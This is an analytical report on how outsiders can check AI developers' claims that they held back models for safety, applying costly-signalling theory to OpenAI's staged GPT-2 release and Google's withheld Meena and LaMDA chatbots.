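# When AI developers say they held back a model for safety: what outsiders can confirm

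## What a claim of restraint asserts and what counts as evidence for it

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in February 2026 that Anthropic had an early version of its chatbot Claude before its rival OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and chose not to release it for fear of starting an arms race, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a shorter account, saying that the company trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and put safety research ahead of public deployment.

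In this report, a restraint claim is a developer's statement that it held back, delayed or limited a system for safety. Developers have made such claims since at least 2019, about systems that write text, hold conversations, imitate voices or find security flaws in software. Some claims concern a withheld model, which the developer has trained but does not offer to the public, or offers only to chosen users. Others concern a staged release, in which the developer publishes a system in steps, from weaker to stronger versions or from few users to many, and runs checks between the steps.

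Such claims are hard to check because a model that was never released may leave outsiders nothing to examine. A trace is anything outsiders can examine, such as a paper, a log, a witness or a sample of output. Corroboration is evidence that does not rest on the word of the party making the claim. A company's blog post about its own model, for example, is a trace but not corroboration, because it still rests on the company's word.

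### Five assertions in one

"We built it and held it back because it was not safe" contains at least five claims, and a reader can accept the earlier ones and still doubt the later ones.

1. The model existed at the stated date.
2. It could do what the developer says it could do.
3. The developer would otherwise have released it.
4. Safety was the deciding reason for not releasing it.
5. Holding it back cost the developer something, or achieved something for everyone else.

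A dated training log would prove that the model existed, but not that it could hold a conversation. Test results could establish that ability without showing that the company meant to sell the model, since laboratories train many models purely as experiments. A launch plan with prices and a date would be good evidence of a counterfactual release, meaning the release that would have happened had safety not been a concern, although launches fall through for many reasons. Minutes of the meeting at which executives cited the danger would bear on motive, but they would not show whether holding the model back made anyone outside the company better off, because a competitor might have released something similar the following week.

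Even proof that a company lost a large sum by keeping a model off the market would not show that it acted for safety. A company that lacked the chips to run the model would have lost the same amount.

In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had models better than GPT-5, then its newest public one, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity", as Fortune (2025) reported. Altman was claiming that the models existed and were strong, and his reason for not releasing them was unrelated to safety. If he had cited danger instead, everything else outsiders could see would have been the same.

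### Reasons other than safety

Limited computing power is one of several ordinary reasons for not releasing a model. Poor quality is probably the most common. A model may be slow or erratic, or may invent facts. A firm can call such a model unsafe without lying, because the term can cover unreliability. Anthropic, for example, lists unreliability alongside toxicity and dishonesty among the ways AI behaviour departs from what its makers intend.

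A developer may also hold back a model because it fears lawsuits, humiliating headlines or lost sales of an older product, or because a government restricts the model. On 30 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce removed restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). When a government limits who may use a model, the limit is evidence of the government's caution, but only weak evidence of the developer's.

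A claim of restraint can also be good publicity. A company that announces a model is too dangerous to release is also announcing that the model is very powerful, and investors and customers may pay more attention to the power than to the danger. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has accused Anthropic of using a "veneer of safety" to market itself. Her accusation concerns the company's general conduct and does not show that any particular decision was insincere. But a claim of restraint can help market a company whether or not the claim is true.

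These reasons for holding back a model should produce different evidence. A chip shortage should hold back the company's other large models at the same time. A quality problem should appear in test scores. A wish to protect an existing product should fade once a rival launches a competing one, since little is left to protect. But a wish not to start a race should fade at the same time, so outsiders cannot distinguish these two motives by the timing of a release.

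A company can hold back a model for both safety and commercial reasons. An engineer worried about misuse, a lawyer worried about liability and a finance chief worried about the chip budget can all favor the same decision. Some of the reasons also overlap. For example, a firm may fear a scandal because it expects the model to hurt someone. Evidence of a commercial reason therefore does not refute a claim of restraint.

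There are two ways to test a claim that safety was the deciding reason for holding back a model. One is to ask whether the developer would have released the model if there had been no safety concern. The other is to ask whether safety alone would have stopped the release. Suppose a model is both dangerous and, because chips are scarce, too expensive to serve. Safety alone would have stopped its release, so the motive was real and sufficient. But the developer would have held the model back even if it had been safe, so the restraint did not change the outcome. The developer could describe its motives honestly and still leave its audience with the false impression that it would otherwise have released the model.

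### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most restraint claims reach the public as plain statements. Economists and political scientists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that a speaker can make without losing anything, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still inform when speaker and listener want the same thing. It is less reliable when a careless speaker would gain by saying the same words as a careful one. AI companies are roughly in this position, since the regulators, recruits and customers they address all prefer careful companies.

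Reputation makes a claim of restraint slightly more credible, because a company that expects to make many such claims has a reason to keep them accurate. That reason exists only if somebody could discover that a claim was false.

The usual remedy is a costly signal, an act that shows intent because a party without that intent would find it too expensive. The classic account is Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In its example, an employer cannot tell which applicants are worth 1 to the employer and which are worth 2. Education to level *y* costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least *y\** and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants stay away if 1 > 2 − *y\**, so *y\** must be above 1. The more productive ones study if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, so *y\** must be below 2. Any threshold between 1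 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly. If education cost both groups the same amount, *y*, no threshold would work, because *y\** would have to be both above 1 and below 1.

A costly action is a credible signal only if it is less of a burden for senders who deserve to be believed than for those who don't. Withholding a model can meet this condition, because a careful laboratory weighs the harm it avoids against the revenue it loses, while a careless one considers only the lost revenue. But a laboratory also loses little by withholding a model that is mediocre or that it lacks the chips to run. Each of these rival reasons for withholding reduces the sacrifice involved, so an observer who cannot rule them out cannot tell whether the laboratory gave up much.

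Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They distinguish four mechanisms, which they take from the political scientist Kai Quek. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) derived these by combining two distinctions, whether the sender takes a loss now or later and whether the loss depends on what the sender does next.

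| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the bill? | CSET's example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the cost falls due only if the sender breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, in one payment or many | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
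| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender can offset the cost by following through | Investment in more interpretable models |

A developer ties its hands when it publishes a promise not to release a model until it passes certain tests. Money spent on outside testers is a sunk cost. Revenue that a developer gives up each month while a finished model sits unused is an installment cost, which is how CSET classified Anthropic's delay of Claude. A reducible cost would be something like a deposit that the developer gets back if it keeps its word. Real signals usually mix these. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost.

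In December 2017, Quek tested whether costly signals make threats more credible in a survey of 1,707 American adults recruited online. Respondents read a short scenario in which Country X threatens war over a piece of territory, then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. Each respondent read about one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low cost made the threat no more credible than no cost did, but a high cost made it considerably more credible. Only reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. If the result carries over to companies, a modest sacrifice should do little to make a restraint claim more persuasive. An earlier game experiment by Quek gave even weaker support for costly signals, as players on the receiving end gave way equally often with and without a sunk-cost signal.

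Quek told the respondents what X had paid, so they did not have to wonder whether the payment had taken place. Outsiders judging an AI company seldom have that certainty, which seriously limits the whole approach. Spence defined a signal as an observable characteristic that the sender can alter, and "observable" is essential. If a laboratory quietly deletes a dangerous model and forgoes a billion dollars, nobody outside learns of it, so nobody's opinion of the laboratory can change. If its chief executive describes the sacrifice five years later, the public receives only a statement about a costly act, which is as easy to make as any other statement. The billion dollars does not make the statement more credible until someone can confirm that the model existed and that the laboratory could have made the money.

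Even visible sacrifices may mislead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States could convince rival states that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper is about governments, but several of the difficulties it describes also apply to AI developers.

One weakness of costly signals is the "power shift problem". A cost that looks large today may be trivial compared with what the sender stands to gain from having the technology. This seriously weakens sunk and installment costs as signals, because the sender pays them whatever it does later, so they don't change its incentives once it has the technology. An aggressive state has at least as much reason as a peaceful one to pay these costs, calm its rivals and wait. Similarly, an AI laboratory could hold back a minor model at modest expense and use the goodwill to escape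 regulation of a major one.

Tied hands should work better because breaking the promise carries a penalty, but someone must be willing and able to impose it. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a government for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, or that other states could punish a country with overwhelming power. This problem is smaller for companies, since even an AI developer far ahead of its rivals must reckon with courts, customers and employees. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising options, though governments have almost no experience with them and the sum at stake would have to outweigh the gains from cheating.

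They also describe a type shift problem. Signalling models usually assume that the sender's character stays fixed, but in practice leaders leave and aims change. A new chief executive at an AI company doesn't change whether it held back a model in 2022, but the appointment weakens the inference that the company will hold back the next one.

Despite these problems, Patell and Guest still see a use for signals, and they treat even diplomatic talk as noisy evidence with some value. Rivals are rarely certain that the worst will happen, so several imperfect signals together may reassure them enough. A simple calculation can show how much value diplomatic talk has.

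### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an observer thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be careful or careless. The laboratory announces that it has held back a model for safety. Suppose 90% of careful laboratories would make this announcement in its position, and 60% of careless ones would too, because it is good publicity.

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. The observer updates by multiplying the odds by this ratio. Even odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, so the announcement raises the probability from 50% to 60%.

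If internal emails from before the decision then come to light, and such emails are ten times more likely to come from a careful laboratory than from a careless one, the odds that the laboratory is careful rise to 15 to 1, or about 94%. A more sceptical observer who started at 20% would move to about 27% after the announcement and about 79% after the emails.

The multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the laboratory is careful, meaning that the first makes the second neither more nor less likely. A newspaper interview in which the chief executive repeats the announcement fails this condition. Any laboratory that made the announcement would repeat it, careful or not, so the ratio for the interview is close to 1 and belief stays near 60%, even after ten such interviews. A large file of evidence for a restraint claim can therefore consist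 mostly of repetitions of one person's statement.

The example is also about the laboratory's character, which doesn't settle whether the particular claim is true. Even a careful laboratory can shelve a model because it lacks chips rather than for safety, and a single bad test can frighten a careless one into holding a model back.

### Restraint that nobody hears about

Under the same invented numbers, silence counts against a laboratory if outsiders know it has withheld a model. If 90% of careful laboratories and 60% of careless ones would announce, then 10% and 40% would stay silent, and silence should lower an observer's confidence that the laboratory is careful from 50% to 20%. But outsiders usually do not know whether there is a withheld model, and then they can infer very little from silence.

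Outsiders hear of restraint in two main ways. Either the developer announces it at the time, or someone describes it after it has ended. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts an announced case. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Few people following AI could have missed it. Amodei's account of the early Claude is an example of the second kind. If a laboratory stopped a project in 2023 and never mentioned it, that case would appear in neither group.

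Developers can have good reasons for saying nothing. If they announce that a model can do something dangerous, competitors and criminals learn that it is possible. CSET notes the tension between being open enough to send a signal and protecting security.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the legitimacy of AI laboratories' voluntary safety commitments as "failing" because the laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards, revise the commitments unilaterally and decide what outsiders learn.

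The known cases are therefore a poor sample, skewed in more than one direction. They leave out quiet restraint, which makes the industry look less careful than it may be. They over-represent restraint that was worth advertising, so publicity is a likelier motive among the known cases than among all cases. They also leave out cases where a developer saw a danger, released the model anyway and kept the discussion to itself. Outsiders cannot say what share of worrying models developers have held back, because they do not know how many there were. Inspecting one model would not be enough to find out, since Patell and Guest point out that ruling out further, undisclosed systems might take measures as invasive as tracking large amounts of computing power.

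## GPT-2, 2019: a model released in stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a program that continues a text by predicting one word after another). The largest version had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it could write a page or more of coherent prose on a subject of the user's choosing, though it usually needed a few tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. Its mistakes included describing fires that burned under water.

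OpenAI published a technical paper, a much smaller model and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, which are the parameter values needed to run it. OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It said people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing.

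OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss how to publish such work. The announcement's seven authors included Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy there, and Dario Amodei, now of Anthropic.

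### The origin of "too dangerous to release"

The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019) attributed the judgement to OpenAI in its headline and, in nearly the same words, in its first sentence. But every statement it quotes from the company is a milder one from the announcement.

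According to The Next Web's reconstruction, OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they publish nothing before a set time, so many alarming headlines appeared at once on 14 February. Half of the email was about GPT-2 and half was about the ethics of releasing such models in general, and the headlines merged the two. OpenAI later explained that it did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous but could not be sure it was harmless, and that it worried more about text generators in general than about GPT-2.

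The headlines exaggerated, but OpenAI had made that easy, since readers who learn that a company is withholding a program for fear of malicious use will naturally conclude that the company thinks it is dangerous. If OpenAI had called GPT-2 dangerous, an uneventful release would have counted against the claim. But OpenAI said "we are not sure", which required only a reasonable doubt in February 2019, and later events cannot easily disprove that. Journalists used the phrase again in 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

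### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes and eventually published them all. Synced (2019) dates the last release to 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Main grounds OpenAI gave for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Misuse risk well below that of the full model; many others could already train something similar |
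| August | 774 million | No malicious use found, and several beneficial uses |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | Text only slightly more credible than at 774 million; no strong evidence of misuse; help for research on detection |

OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower figures for the first three sizes: 117, 345 and 762 million.

In February OpenAI said it would discuss its strategy publicly in six months, but it did not promise any further releases. In May it announced a staged release and a plan to share the larger versions privately with research partners. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described this as a revision of the company's stance. By November, however, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan". The plan first appears in the public record in May, after three months of criticism, though OpenAI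 may have intended the stages from the start.

OpenAI also never set a threshold for release. In May it listed factors it had weighed, including how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model, how soon others would replicate it, and how much demand there was for good uses. In August it said that a worrying finding from a partner or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might stop the final release. It did not say how worrying the finding or how extensive the misuse would have to be. Outsiders could follow the company's reasoning afterwards, but without a threshold they could not have predicted the decision or shown that it broke the company's own rule.

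### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) is the main account of the work between releases. Four outside institutions studied the 774-million-parameter version and the then-unreleased full model.

Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's text. In one group, 72% of readers judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and chosen which to show, to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's output. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models. It released the 774-million-parameter version in the same post.

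In a second survey, Cornell researchers asked 200 people per model to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to publish the full model.

The two largest models' scores differ by 0.19 points. If we assume that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, the difference between two separate groups of 200 would have a standard error of 0.2. The 0.19-point gap could easily be due to chance, while the 0.65-point gap between the 355 and 774 million versions would be more than three standard errors. The survey therefore supports OpenAI's reading that readers found the two largest models about equally credible.

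The survey is weaker evidence for the decision to publish. OpenAI compared the full model with one it had released three months earlier, and in a staged release each new version can look like a small addition to what is already public. If the earlier model was harmful, a slightly better one would be too. The survey also didn't measure what might matter most to a propagandist, such as how much less human editing the larger model needed.

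Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied deliberate misuse. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on specialised texts) for four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each. Automatic detectors had low accuracy on that output, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The study showed that extremists could adapt the model, but not that they would do so or that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

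The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still worked after fine-tuning and whether a detector built for one model worked on another.

OpenAI also built its own detector, which caught about 95% of the full model's text. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use. It also found that larger models' output was harder to classify, but that training a detector on such output made the detector more accurate and robust.

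A hypothetical example shows why 95% accuracy is too low. Suppose 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the human posts. It will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts will be human-written. A detector that catches 99.9% of machine-written posts and wrongly flags 0.1% of human ones will flag 9,990 machine-written posts and only 990 human ones.

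OpenAI looked for misuse of the versions it had published. By November it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

Before the final release, the credibility scores and the lack of known misuse favoured publication, while the propaganda study and the detection results gave reasons for caution. OpenAI responded to the detection results by arguing that publishing the full model would help researchers build better detectors. It conceded that publishing its own detector would also help adversaries evade it.

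### How quickly others built the same thing

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues describe replications in Munich and at Brown University. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, two graduate students with no background in language modelling built the Brown model, and one of them, Vanya Cohen, had recently finished a master's degree. They completed the model in August and made it public.

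Replicating GPT-2 was not expensive by the standards of a company or a government. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 375*, cites a public estimate that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019. That estimate is for OpenAI's own model, not the Brown students' replication, but it indicates what a replicator would have needed to spend.

If the Brown model was as good as the original, OpenAI's decision kept a full-sized GPT-2 from the public for about six months, not nine. The decision did less to stop anyone with money and skill, since several groups had privately built their own versions by then. In August, the chip company Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the one OpenAI was still holding back. The last two months or so of the delay served mostly to demonstrate staged release. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, it noted that others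 had released larger models since August, and that it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

Clark suspects that some researchers built and published similar models because the secrecy made them want to prove OpenAI wrong, and that an ordinary release would have led to fewer copies. That is a plausible account of the Brown project, but the secrecy still delayed public access to the technology, because an ordinary release would have put the full model online in February.

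Some developers followed OpenAI's example instead. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of GROVER, their own text generator, and the start-up Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its generator, HAIM. OpenAI could not have forced any of them to wait, so the six months depended partly on their willingness to do so.

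### Hype, closed science and unproven danger

The announcement angered many academics. A day later, Howard (2019) summarised their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. Some said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to attract media attention. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, objected that journalists could use the large model before publication while no researcher he knew of had seen it.

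Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student and former OpenAI intern, set out the case for suspicion fairly in *OpenAI's GPT-2*. OpenAI was then a non-profit, so publicity probably brought in donations, and it had clearly courted reporters. Lowe concluded that outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI mainly wanted influence and money. He believed OpenAI because he knew many of the people involved, which was a reasonable basis for his own opinion but did not help anyone who didn't know them.

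A second group of critics argued that OpenAI was damaging open science. VentureBeat pointed out that other researchers could not fully verify the results. Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because a large language model was the best available tool for detecting text it had generated. OpenAI's detection results partly support him. But from May, researchers could train detectors without the weights, because OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples of text from each size of model, including the full one.

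The EFF, a digital rights organisation, criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them. This objection has held up best, because Clark now largely agrees with it. He wrote in 2024 that OpenAI had predicted the right kinds of misuse but had not run enough experiments to support each prediction. For example, it had warned that people would use the model to impersonate others online but had not tested this.

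OpenAI's reply in 2019 was mostly about precedent. Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. This answers the criticism that GPT-2 was too weak to matter, since OpenAI could practice on a model that wasn't dangerous. But if the purpose was practice, withholding GPT-2 is poor evidence that OpenAI had found anything alarming in it.

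Some outsiders accepted the argument in part. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy but might be valuable as a precedent. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but doubted that it had "warranted" all the fanfare, although his own institute had adopted the same method. The magazine The Gradient published both an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model and an essay defending the company, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*.

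### How the participants describe it now

In 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" relative to the model's apparent power. It linked that caution to an old belief that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task about as well as a person, would arrive in a sudden jump. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a harsher version with "disproportionate" instead of "outsized", so OpenAI appears to have softened the text after publishing it.

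Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, accused it of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that the decision was not based at all on a belief in sudden jumps, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time. He granted that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but argued that nobody could have known this in February 2019 and that a good outcome would not have made it responsible to take the risk.

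Clark, now at Anthropic, criticizes the decision more strongly than Brundage does. He thinks OpenAI misjudged when the harms would come and how severe they would be, and he doubts that withholding the model could have worked for long. By his rough calculation, training a GPT-2 cost about $250 in 2024, some 200 times less than the 2019 estimate. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, estimated the cost at around $20.

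The three accounts disagree about whether the caution was wise, but all of them attribute it to worry about misuse. This agreement is some evidence that the worry was real. Clark works for a competitor and was willing to admit mistakes, and Brundage was publicly attacking his former employer, so either could have called the decision a publicity stunt. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because both men helped make the decision and admitting to a stunt would have embarrassed them too.

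### Applying the five questions

The model existed, and anyone has been able to download the full version since November 2019. That release alone doesn't prove that OpenAI had the model in February, but journalists had used a demonstration version by then, and the outside partners worked with the full model during the year.

GPT-2's abilities are equally well established. OpenAI had published hundreds of unselected samples along with the impressive ones, and after November anyone could compare its claims with the model itself. Those claims had been fairly modest, far more so than the headlines.

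OpenAI would very probably have released the full model immediately if it had had no safety concerns. Clark recalls that the standard process was to publish the paper, code and model together, and Howard described the field as usually extremely open about sharing trained models. A shortage of chips cannot explain the delay, because people who download a model run it on their own machines. OpenAI also eventually published the weights, which it would probably not have done if it had been protecting a product.

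The motive is less certain. OpenAI had predicted in its charter, nearly a year earlier, that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. If it had wanted only headlines, it had them by 15 February and had little need to spend the next nine months arranging outside studies, some of which gave reasons for caution. But it might have done the same to build a lasting reputation for responsibility. No internal record of the decision is public. On this evidence, concern about misuse is the most likely main reason, provided that "safety" includes setting a precedent for later, stronger models.

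By holding back the model, OpenAI lost goodwill among researchers and used some staff time. It lost little or no revenue, since it would have given the model away, so the delay was weak evidence that its safety concerns were sincere. OpenAI gained several months of research on misuse, and at least three other developers followed its example. Solaiman noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that some experts still recommended staged release.

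### What "no misuse was found" can mean

OpenAI's failure to find misuse of GPT-2 does not show whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI would have found no misuse if the model was harmless, or if it was dangerous and the delay worked, so the finding barely favors either explanation over the other.

A third possibility is that misuse took place and nobody noticed. OpenAI itself had concluded from its research that machine-written text was difficult to detect, and a competent propagandist would have had no reason to disclose which software had written the posts. OpenAI may also have been looking for the wrong things in 2019. After two years of offering GPT-3 and other models to developers, it found that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

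The monitoring before November was also limited because it covered only the three smaller versions. It could show that people were not visibly abusing the 774-million-parameter model, but OpenAI had to extrapolate to the full model.

The final release was a better test, because if the full GPT-2 had been very dangerous, serious harm should have followed once anyone could download it. Clark judged in 2024 that all the predicted misuses did occur, but mostly with much better systems released far later. This is fairly good evidence that the full GPT-2 did little damage after November 2019. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened in February, when there were no published detectors for the model's text and fewer people knew that a computer could write a plausible news story. Those conditions changed over the nine months, partly through OpenAI's own work, so the lack of serious harm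 after November cannot show that the wait was unnecessary.

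## Google's Meena and LaMDA, 2020 to 2023: a chatbot kept inside the company

On 28 January 2020, less than three months after OpenAI published the full GPT-2, Google announced a chatbot called Meena. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) described a model with 2.6 billion parameters that could talk about almost any subject. In the last paragraph, Adiwardana and Luong said that Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo" because of safety and bias challenges, but that it might release the model itself in the coming months to help other researchers.

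Google then built a larger version, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), and did not open that to general use either. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. About ten weeks later, on 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a public chatbot based partly on the same work. Google had objected to a public release for three years and dropped the objection within weeks of ChatGPT's success, so it is reasonable to ask whether safety had been the real reason for it.

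### What Google published about the models

Both models certainly existed. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes Meena's design and its 30 days of training, and Google posted conversations with the model online. Former employees at odds with Google later described the same systems.

Human judges assessed whether each of Meena's replies made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Specificity was needed as a measure because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" scored 70% for making sense. Averaged over the two measures, Meena scored 79%, people scored 86% and the best rival chatbots scored 56%.

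Outsiders could check only part of what Google reported about Meena. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), from a rival team that compared its own chatbot with Meena, noted that Google had not released the model, the set of test conversations, or the wording of the question it asked judges. The people chatting with Meena in the published conversations were employees who knew which program they were talking to.

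Meena's developers had measured only whether its replies made sense and were specific, so Google published no figures for the safety problem it gave as its reason for withholding the model.

Google did publish such figures for LaMDA. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes versions with up to 137 billion parameters, about 50 times Meena's size. The researchers had people try to provoke the model into harmful, biased or misleading replies, and set aside 1,458 turns of these conversations as a test. Three raters judged each reply, which counted as safe if, for each of Google's safety rules, at least two of them found no violation. The researchers also measured "groundedness": of the replies that made claims about the world, the share that an authoritative source could support.

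| Version | Safe replies | Factual replies with support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, before fine-tuning | 84.8% | 45.0% |
| 137 billion, before fine-tuning | 88.0% | 57.9% |
| 137 billion, fine-tuned for quality and safety | 94.6% | 67.9% |
| 137 billion, full LaMDA | 95.2% | 73.2% |

Making the model almost 70 times larger raised its safety score by only about three points. Fine-tuning raised it more. The developers trained LaMDA to predict how raters would judge its replies, so that it could write several drafts, discard those likely to break a rule and send the best of the rest. They also trained it to check facts with a search tool before replying. When a tester asked how to get rid of homeless people, the version without fine-tuning proposed sending them to war, while LaMDA suggested offering them help. But LaMDA still made factual errors, such as telling one user that the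 cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin, who never went to the moon, had brought back rocks from it.

On this test LaMDA gave about 70 unsafe replies, and more than a quarter of its factual replies lacked support, though some of those may have been true. At a failure rate of 4.8%, 10 million equally provocative messages a day would produce 480,000 unsafe replies, a serious problem for a company of Google's size. But ordinary users are less provocative than the testers, and the score counted mildly rude and dangerous replies as equal failures.

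Google's researchers did not regard LaMDA as finished. Thoppilan and colleagues called it a recipe from which Google might eventually make versions fit for release, and in *LaMDA*, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) described the work on measuring safety as "very early". The figures make it believable that the model was not ready, but they cannot show that it failed a standard, because none of the researchers named a score that would have been good enough. The figures also date from January 2022, and executives had begun refusing to release the chatbot two years earlier, when it was smaller and probably did worse.

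### The engineers who wanted to launch

The fullest account of those refusals is a Wall Street Journal article of March 2023, also available as Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. Daniel De Freitas had started the chatbot as a side project around 2018. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models, joined later. The two pushed Google to give outside researchers access, tried to get the chatbot into Google Assistant, and then asked for a public demo. Executives repeatedly turned them down, saying at least once that the program did not meet Google's standards for the safety and fairness of AI systems.

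Most of the Journal's sources were anonymous, but two gave their names. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, said that the Meena team had wanted at least a limited release, like GPT-2's. According to Nemade, Google's leaders rejected this because the chatbot fell short of the company's AI principles, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had announced in 2018. Blake Lemoine, an engineer, said that Google had considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022. He said that Google dropped the plan when his belief that LaMDA was sentient caused controversy inside the company. Google later fired Lemoine for publishing conversations with the model.

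These engineers are unusually good witnesses to what the executives said. They had lost the argument, so they had little reason to make the executives look principled, and they could have told the Journal if they thought "safety" was an excuse. They are less reliable about how good the chatbot was, because a story about timid managers holding back a brilliant invention flatters its inventors. They could also report only the reasons they heard, and the executives may have had others. A Google spokesman told the Journal that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons over the years" and that a research prototype is a long way from a product that people can safely use every day.

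An internal review of the launch proposal, written in 2020 or 2021, would be better evidence than anyone's memory, because its writers could not have known that ChatGPT would succeed. The US government's antitrust case over Google's search business is one place to look for it, since lawyers in such cases can demand company records and question executives under oath.

Fair evidence suggests that Google would otherwise have released something. When it announced LaMDA in May 2021, it named Assistant, Search and its Workspace office software as products it hoped to make more conversational, according to 9to5Google's *Google has looked at integrating LaMDA into Assistant since 2020*. The Assistant team had tried using LaMDA to answer users' questions. Pichai told the podcast Cheeky Pint in 2026 that Google launched a restricted version in 2022 through an app called AI Test Kitchen. But none of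 this is a dated plan to launch a full public chatbot.

### Reputation, quality, cost and advertising

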